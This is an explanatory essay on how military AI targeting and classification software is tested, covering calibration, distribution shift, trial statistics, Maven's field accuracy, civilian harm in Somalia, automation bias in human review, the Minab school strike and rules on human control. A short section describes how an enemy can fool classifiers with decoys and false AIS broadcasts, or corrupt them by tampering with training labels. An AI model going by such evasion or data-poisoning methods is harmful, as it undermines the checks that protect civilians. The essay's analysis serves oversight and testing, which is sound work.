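Calibration means that the program's stated confidence matches its success rate. When a well-calibrated classifier reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Testers can sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

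calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers × |success rate − stated confidence|)

For example, a classifier gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 480 (80%) are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 240 (60%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points. All of the error comes from the more confident answers, which a crew is most likely to act on. A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If half the ships are warships, a classifier that reports a 50% chance for every ship is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a crew tell which ones are warships.

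Robustness is how well a program's performance holds up when conditions change. System reliability is the chance that the equipment, software and people together do the job. For example, a ship's defence might require the radar to detect a missile (95% likely), the data to reach the combat system (97%), a classifier to label the missile correctly (99%) and the crew to act in time (90%). If these steps fail independently, the defence works 82% of the time. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 83%, whereas halving the crew's failures would raise it to 87%.

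A correct detection can also lead to an attack on people who may be civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

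If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in treating it as a threat. A test that counts detected vehicles would score this case as a success. Accurate software can also work from outdated intelligence, a problem that arose with the school in Minab.

### When conditions differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A ship classifier trained on clear-weather photographs might label 95% of new ones correctly, largely by picking out thin details such as masts and antennas. Haze hides those details first, so the classifier's accuracy in haze might be only 60%. If a patrol area is hazy on 30% of days, accuracy over a year averages 84.5%, which may look acceptable. But on hazy days it is still 60%, and the crew's lookouts can't see well enough to correct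 the mistakes.

Engineers can add hazy photographs to the training set, but only if they anticipate haze. They may still overlook sea ice or the glare of a low sun.

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep conditions the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original.

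A change of sensor can degrade performance much more. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images taken from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, yet its stated confidence was about 90%. The program was no longer calibrated, so analysts could not tell from its stated confidence that it was usually wrong.

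#### Maven's accuracy in the field

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites Katrina Manson's book as saying that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. In February 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and around 30% in snow. The version the Pentagon used against Iran in 2026 could be much better, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an accuracy figure for it.

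It is also unclear exactly what these percentages measure. If a scene contains 100 vehicles and a program marks 50 objects, 30 of which are vehicles, it has found 30% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are correct. A commander needs the first figure to judge the risk of missing launchers and the second to judge the risk of striking the wrong object.

All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One, so its models have to work in deserts, jungles and snow. Good results in one region are weak evidence that the models will work in another. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, says the test plans it approves, which cover all kinds of weapons, often include too little testing in arctic and tropical conditions.

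### Deception and corrupted data

An enemy can cause distribution shift on purpose, with decoys, camouflage or false AIS broadcasts. A failure rate measured on ordinary ships is then a poor guide to how often a classifier will fail against that enemy. If the classifier fails on 1% of ships in a test, an enemy who learns what those ships have in common can try to make many more of its own ships look like them. A navy can have a separate team try to fool the classifier first, but even if that team fails, a more skilled or patient enemy might still succeed.

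Training data can contain wrong labels because annotators make mistakes or someone has tampered with the data. The effect depends on where the errors are. In a set of 100,000 images, 150 wrong labels scattered at random would probably do little harm. But if all 150 are among the only 200 images of a rare class of ship, three-quarters of that class's examples are mislabeled.

An ordinary test could miss this. Engineers often set aside part of the same collection for testing, so the test labels contain the same errors and the model scores well by repeating them. A test set collected and labelled by different people is a better check.

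Deliberate tampering usually requires access to a network, and many US systems are vulnerable to cyberattack. In fiscal year 2025 DOT&E assessed whether 12 systems could survive attack and judged four not survivable and two only partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. These results are a reason for testers to check whether anyone could reach a particular model's training data, though they don't show that anyone could.

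### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time by setting this equal to 0.05. For small p, the answer is close to

p = 3 ÷ n

A run of 300 trials without an error shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

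| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if all seven LRASM missiles in the March 2025 test hit their target, the missile could still plausibly fail about one time in three under the same conditions. A single failure also makes a strict target harder to meet. One failure in 300 trials raises the highest plausible failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers would need roughly 470 trials with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%.

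The acceptable error rate depends on how often the software makes a decision. A classifier that checks 1,000 tracks a day with an error rate of one in 10,000 will make a mistake about once every ten days.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who takes 30 frames from each of ten ship videos has 300 images, but a classifier that recognises a ship in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. In the worst case, the 300 images are equivalent to only ten trials, and a perfect score would leave a failure rate as high as 26% plausible.

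#### Why real trials are scarce

At a hypothetical $3 million a missile, 300 live firings would cost $900 million, excluding targets and range time. Actual test programmes are much smaller. The AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on air-defence radars, succeeded in only one of three tests in fiscal year 2025, according to FlightGlobal. With so few tests, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The two failures are more useful for finding faults than for estimating reliability.

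Missile-defence tests are also rare. In the same year, according to DOT&E, the Aegis system on Guam showed an initial ability to intercept a medium-range ballistic missile. Aegis also detected and tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic missile, but only simulated the engagement.

Practice targets differ from real weapons too. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that the Navy's supersonic target drone still needs the ability to perform the evasive manoeuvres and steep dives of some anti-ship missiles. The uncrewed ship that the Navy uses for close-in defence tests is nearing the end of its service life.

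Combat provides realistic trials, but navies can't choose a representative sample of them. Warships faced few missile attacks in the decades before the Houthi campaign, and recordings from that campaign cover only the weapons and tactics the Houthis used. Destroyed contacts are also hard to label, because often nobody can establish what they were. Vasankari proposes building operator feedback and labelling into military data systems. This would preserve more of what crews know, but it would also record their mistaken beliefs.

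#### What simulation can add

A computer can simulate 30,000 missile attacks overnight, but the runs are not independent trials of a real ship because they all share the simulator's errors. For example, if real missiles weave in the last few kilometres and the simulated ones fly straight, the defence could succeed in every run and still fail against the first real missile.

Testers usually validate a simulator by using it to predict the results of live firings, then comparing the predictions with what happened. If the predictions hold across different speeds, weather and manoeuvres, testers have some reason to trust the simulator for conditions between those they tested. DOT&E wants more simulation because safety, security and cost limit live tests, but it insists on this kind of validation. It reports that programmes testing shipboard electronic warfare recently had only two threat models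 that the intelligence agencies had validated. It also reports that rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon produces validated models of them.

Simulation is more convincing when it reveals a failure, because engineers can trace the failure to a cause and check whether the real system has the same fault.

#### Testing again after retraining

Retraining changes a model's weights, so the old test results no longer apply directly. On 1,000 recorded cases, a new version might fix 35 old errors but make 25 new ones, raising the number it gets right from 950 to 960. If most of the new errors involve one type of missile, the new version has a serious weakness despite its higher score.

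Engineers can rerun every new version on the same recorded cases, which takes little effort and catches many such problems. But if they keep choosing the version that does best on those cases, the score gradually becomes a less reliable guide to performance on new ones. Live trials can't solve this, since a model retrained monthly would need 3,600 successful trials a year to support the 1% claim for every version. Testing every version would be harder still if each ship retrained its own model at sea.

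### What official testers and auditors have found

DOT&E's March 2026 annual report to Congress covers weapons and networks, including many with no known machine learning. The office judged 16 of 26 tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. Reasons for the shortfalls included test versions that differed from the fielded ones, poor simulation and too little data. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, the office lacked the data for a full judgement.

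Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, DOT&E found four effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of a decline, because if the true rate were still 53%, chance would produce four or fewer about one year in five. Three of 13 systems, or 23%, were suitable, meaning reliable, safe and supportable enough for use in the field, compared with 48% before. If the true rate were still 48%, chance would produce a result that poor about 6% of the time, so this is stronger evidence of a problem, although the mix of systems changes from year to year.

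DOT&E now has fewer people to do this work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous number. He said a review had found redundant functions. DOT&E says it will study how recent cuts across the Pentagon's testing workforce have affected expertise. It also says measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes specialists in software integration and data analysis.

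DOT&E plans to overhaul testing policy so that evaluators can use data from contractors' tests and from early versions already in service. This could help with the shortage of trials, but contractors have an interest in good results, and data from an early version may not apply to the next one. Collecting evidence after fielding also means that crews encounter some failures before evaluators do.

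GAO's audits of the joint command plan and the Army's new network mainly covered planning, cost and schedules, so they are not evidence of how often the software is wrong.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Because so little test data has been published, researchers have looked for evidence in the results of strikes. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures, which come from Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces.

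| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths can be attributed to the extra strikes and 19 to the higher death rate per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the shares were 9 of 64 before and 31 of 153 after, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

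US strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The largest increase was in 2017, when Maven was absent until December. Maven was supposed to help find more targets, so it could still have contributed to the extra strikes.

The change in US rules better explains that jump. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty told Democracy Now! that this lowered the standard for a strike from near certainty that it would harm no civilians to reasonable certainty. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that less senior commanders could now authorise strikes. However, Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command,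 said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard. If his commanders kept to it, the new rules explain the number of strikes better than the deaths per strike. The "before" period also includes nine months after the declaration, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Maven from that of the rules.

Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. If counting became more thorough after that, better records could explain part of the rise.

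Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The study's more cautious claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is a fair reply to people who say it did, but it doesn't show that Maven failed to reduce harm. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths to 0.7 per strike, for example, the observed 0.52 would mean something had made strikes safer. Early Maven models were also trained on drone footage from Somalia, so they may have worked better there than the low accuracy figures for new terrain suggest.

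Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures. Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the published article. Official casualty counts from the period can't settle the question either. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Africa Command's count would therefore be zero before Maven and two after, far too few to compare.

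The US military has been more open about some strikes in Iraq. Airwars reports that Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said in February 2024 that Maven had helped identify the targets of these strikes, and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. If the Pentagon released the same information for every strike, researchers could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same country and under the same rules.

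## Human review of targets prepared by machine

Little public evidence shows how often targeting software is wrong, so armed forces point to human review as the safeguard, arguing that a person will catch the software's mistakes before anyone fires. This works if the reviewer has enough time, has information the software lacks, can recognise an error and is free to reject the target. On 28 February 2026 US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab after the site had passed several human reviews. Officials who described the Pentagon's investigation said the staff were short of time and relied on an outdated record.

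### What a reviewer needs

A longer target list leaves less time for each target unless the number of reviewers grows too. Ten reviewers working 12 hours a day for two days can spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That is enough time to read a file and look at a picture, but probably not to order a new image or find out where a label came from.

Reviewers also need evidence from outside the file. If the file labels a building a barracks and shows only its roof, even a careful reviewer will probably accept the label. Adding reviewers helps little if they all consult the same database entry.

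Rare errors are hard to recognise because reviewers come to expect the next target to be correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people missed more errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore bring less improvement than expected. If it reduces the wrong targets in a list of 1,000 from 50 to 10, but reviewers who used to catch 80% of them now catch 20%, the number they miss falls only from 10 to 8.

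A reviewer's freedom to reject a target depends on more than rank. An approval rarely needs explaining, whereas a rejection can delay an operation. Even an officer with the authority to overrule others may be slow to use it, as happened on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

Reviewers can also reject correct answers. The share of wrong decisions after a review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

where e is the share of the software's answers that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and r is the share of correct answers that they wrongly change. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch half of these but also reject 3% of the valid ones. They prevent 10 wrongful strikes and lose 29 valid targets, so the total number of mistakes rises from 20 to 39. In a headquarters this can still be a good trade, because staff can often return to a wrongly rejected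 depot another day. A ship that wrongly dismisses a real missile may not get a second chance.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a program's advice despite evidence that the program is reliable. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology itself.

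#### A survey in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, would take advice when identifying aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received advice attributed to either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

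People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and more knowledge corrects this. Describing the program as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

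These figures measure how often people relied on advice, which is not the same as bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. On average, people got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to a well-tested program. The researchers also didn't assign people their AI background, so another trait, such as general caution, might explain why the more experienced group changed fewer answers.

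#### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the right answer.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
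|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the better measure of automation bias because it covers only the rounds where the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Practice scores matter because the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who already know the answer need less help. Even after this adjustment, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

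The figures for rejecting correct advice look less reliable. The researchers say they counted rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If they included rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, someone who was already right and changed nothing would count as rejecting good advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion could then be much lower than 45%.

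The study doesn't show that military training caused the cadets' better results. The cadets may have differed from the public before they began training, they took the test three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The cadets paid more attention than the public to claims about testing. They changed 8.5% of their answers when they were told the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' caution is useful only if officers in the field receive honest information about how well a program has done in tests.

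Automation bias could also be stronger in a headquarters than in this experiment. Every participant answered before seeing the advice, whereas a target file usually arrives already labeled. The experiment also couldn't test whether people overlook a problem when a program gives no warning, which is the kind of automation bias that officials describe in the Minab case.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

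People can also make a wrong decision from correct data. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser fired at the airliner about seven minutes later.

Crew members reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing, and they linked it to a military IFF code although the ship's Aegis system had recorded a civilian one. Aegis did not use machine learning. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had supplied accurate data and that the crew, under stress, had interpreted events to fit the attack they expected.

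Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude and IFF codes, but people had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues overstate the system's role when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. They treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, but misreading a number under stress is different from distrusting the computer that displayed it.

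The case supports the argument for better aids, because a clear "climbing" symbol beside the track might have corrected the crew's belief. A fixed rule could produce that symbol from successive altitude readings. The case also weakens the argument for relying on human review, because the ship already had the correct data and the people checking them introduced the error. It is unclear whether the ship would have done better in automatic mode, which would have followed engagement rules chosen by the same crew.

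### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on the first day of the war with Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its information about the Pentagon's internal inquiry comes from unnamed officials who took part in that inquiry. Several other news outlets repeat Bloomberg's findings but don't independently confirm them.

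The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. In the following week, two unnamed officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*).

The reported death tolls differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's count, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gives the highest figures.

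| Who gave the figure | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 students |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, in March | Not stated | 150 students |
| Iranian officials, in March | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys and 47 girls, which conflicts with the earlier description of the victims as mostly girls. It also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

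#### An old label and a correction that went nowhere

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

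Bloomberg reports that an American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database kept the old label.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and playground. The officials may have had an older or less detailed image, or not recognised what they saw.

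Former officials who spoke to Albergotti blame the people who built the target lists. They say a web search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. They describe a computer-vision tool that can compare old and new satellite images. Reviewers would normally have asked for this comparison only if they had already noticed something odd, and a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to ask.

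#### The compressed schedule and Maven

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. The New Indian Express reports that after negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg, as quoted by NDTV, that "haste can lead to errors". She distinguished a rush to hit planned targets from the urgency of responding to an attack. A school building can't move, so taking another day to check it would have carried much less risk than delaying a strike on a mobile launcher.

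The site entered the Maven Smart System with a military label that was years old and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven helped to select and rank targets during the campaign, but the published accounts don't show that AI chose the school. They also don't explain whether a learned model, ordinary software or a member of staff gave the site its priority.

The officials also say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Someone who believes that software checks the age of every record will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record is current, even if the software makes no such check.

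Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often have a different idea of what such tools do. Palantir has an interest in this defence, but it is plausible, because software can work as specified while its users skip a check they wrongly think it performs.

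#### Reviews that shared one mistake

The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military label remained high as intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed it. A lawyer who receives a file that two specialists have approved may reasonably think it has been checked, but their approval adds nothing if neither questioned the label. NDTV's claim that the AI "lacks human oversight" is misleading, because people reviewed the target and missed the error.

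Civilian-harm specialists might have questioned the label. They map where civilians live and work, estimate how many may be present and propose less dangerous ways to attack. Bloomberg reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team from ten to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blame on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials don't know whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

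None of these accounts describes a reviewer who wanted to reject the target but could not. An impeachment resolution that DeCamp quotes accuses Hegseth of removing the most senior military lawyers responsible for independent oversight. Removing them could have made other lawyers less willing to object, but the resolution doesn't show that this affected the strike.

The outdated label explains the strike better than any other reported failure. If the label had been correct, the school should have come off the list, however fast the schedule. The old label would still have been in the database without Maven, and the same reviewers could still have approved the site, though more slowly. More time, more staff or less trust in the software would have improved the chance of catching the mistake, but nobody can say by how much.

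#### An unpublished investigation

In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The officials say the investigation has been almost complete for several months. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

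By mid-October, Pentagon officials planned to hold back the main report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released it yet. A United Nations fact-finding mission has published its own conclusion that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The finding about over-reliance on AI still depends on unnamed officials' accounts of a report the public can't read.

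### Software that looks for reasons to reject a target

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and search for reasons to disqualify the target. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many wrong targets the functions had caught or missed, or how many valid ones they had flagged.

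Such a tool could compare a label's date with the dates of later images, look for new walls or playgrounds, and search public listings and other databases for schools and clinics. Checking dates needs only a fixed rule, but finding a playground in an image is a reasonable use of a learned model.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the tool flags 8 of them along with 5% of the valid ones. Staff would then have about 58 targets to examine, which at two hours each would take just under 120 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list. Even with many false alarms, the tool would help staff spend their limited time on the most doubtful targets.

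But staff could come to rely too heavily on this tool as well. If reviewers used to find 3 of the 10 wrong targets themselves and now examine only the flagged ones, the tool has to find at least 4 to improve on that. A tool that could search only the main database would probably have missed the school in Minab, because the analyst's correction was in another system.

A fairer test would use sites whose status is already known, including former bases that now contain schools. Testers would report the share of unsuitable sites the tool flagged and the share of valid targets it wrongly flagged. They should also measure how many errors staff found with and without the tool, since a good tool can still make users less careful.

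The Pentagon could also fix the records directly by connecting the databases in which analysts record corrections and requiring a recent image before anyone approves a fixed target. A label would then expire unless someone confirmed it. This would have addressed the known error in the Minab case, but it would create a lot of work because the target lists go back decades.

The case for rebuilding the civilian-harm teams rests mainly on professional opinion. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the Pentagon's programme, which ran from 2022 to 2025, would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They know the work well, but the article doesn't compare similar operations with and without these teams.

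Training and display design may also help. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend both after studying accidents in driving, aviation and air defence, although case studies can't show how large the benefit would be. The study of West Point cadets cites a review that found the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can instead increase misplaced trust. A headquarters could apply this by having an imagery analyst describe a site before seeing its label. An analyst who wrote "football pitch and painted walls" would then have had to explain why the file listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

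Commanders could test human review by secretly adding wrong targets to the list in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Even reviewers who caught all 20 of 20 planted errors could plausibly miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run, so the exercise would need repeating. It would also need to give reviewers as little time as they had before the war with Iran.

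## What rules on human control require

The main US rule on human control covers weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It does not cover a program that draws up a target list for people to approve, so it does not require commanders to test those reviewers in this way. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. In November 2026 they allowed two more years to write an instrument but did not commit to a binding treaty.

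### Two standards

Campaigners and many states want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase, which the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013, still has no agreed definition. Most versions require commanders to understand what a weapon is likely to do, to limit its targets, where it operates and for how long, and to be able to intervene.

The United States instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgment means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but needn't control it manually.

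| Stage | Meaningful human control, in most proposals | Appropriate human judgment, under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Commanders can predict the weapon's effects and limit its targets, area and running time | Realistic tests, trained operators and a legal review |
| During an attack | Someone supervises the weapon and can stop it in time | The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or stops, or asks an operator |
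| After an attack | Investigators can trace the result to a responsible person | Staff can audit the technology, monitor it in service and retest it after changes |

The directive and meaningful human control differ most in what they require during an attack. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions off, but it doesn't require anyone to watch the attack. For example, a commander might send an armed drone to search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for air-defence radars for two hours, with no radio link. The directive would allow this if the drone had passed its reviews and the commander had good reason to expect only enemy radars there. Some supporters of meaningful human control would accept it over empty desert, where the commander can foresee what the drone will find, but not beside a civilian airport that has its own radar.

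The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people, as well as those whose effects nobody can predict. US policy has no such ban.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war applies whichever standard of human control a state prefers. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out its main duties in an attack. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties as binding.

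Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose the means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian.

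A missile depot might have 20 civilian workers by day and 2 at night. If the depot will be just as valuable a target after dark, the rule of precaution requires the attacker to wait. Under the rule of proportionality, the attacker must then decide whether destroying the depot justifies two expected deaths. Software can help estimate how many civilians will be there, but it can't calculate whether the attack is proportionate, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. If a program ranks targets by a formula that includes civilian deaths, someone has already chosen how much weight to give those deaths.

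The law also sets no percentage for distinction, so a classifier's 90% confidence does not establish that a target is lawful. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Staff should get a newer image whenever they easily can, whatever the score.

The protocol places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In a headquarters, those people are the planners and the commander, not the software. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports the UN's position that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But an engineer who set a detection threshold a year earlier may have influenced the attack more than the officer who approved it, and it is hard to say that the engineer planned it.

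Formal responsibility can also have little effect. A commander who honestly and reasonably believed a target file usually commits no war crime, although the state may still have broken the law. The better a program's record, the more reasonable it is to believe its output. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

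Establishing what went wrong takes records and staff. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike.

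### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

These definitions depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the software is. Aegis in its automatic mode and the Phalanx gun fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, although both can follow rules that engineers and crews wrote. The definition excludes a neural network that proposes a thousand targets to a commander.

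Anti-ship missiles are harder to classify. A missile sent against one particular flotilla is semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a general class, such as a model of tank or aircraft, doesn't count as a specific group, so a missile that may attack any frigate of a certain class would be autonomous. A missile that locks on after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the selected targets. That condition is harder to meet when a merchant ship is ten kilometres from the target frigate. Public descriptions of LRASM don't show which category it belongs to.

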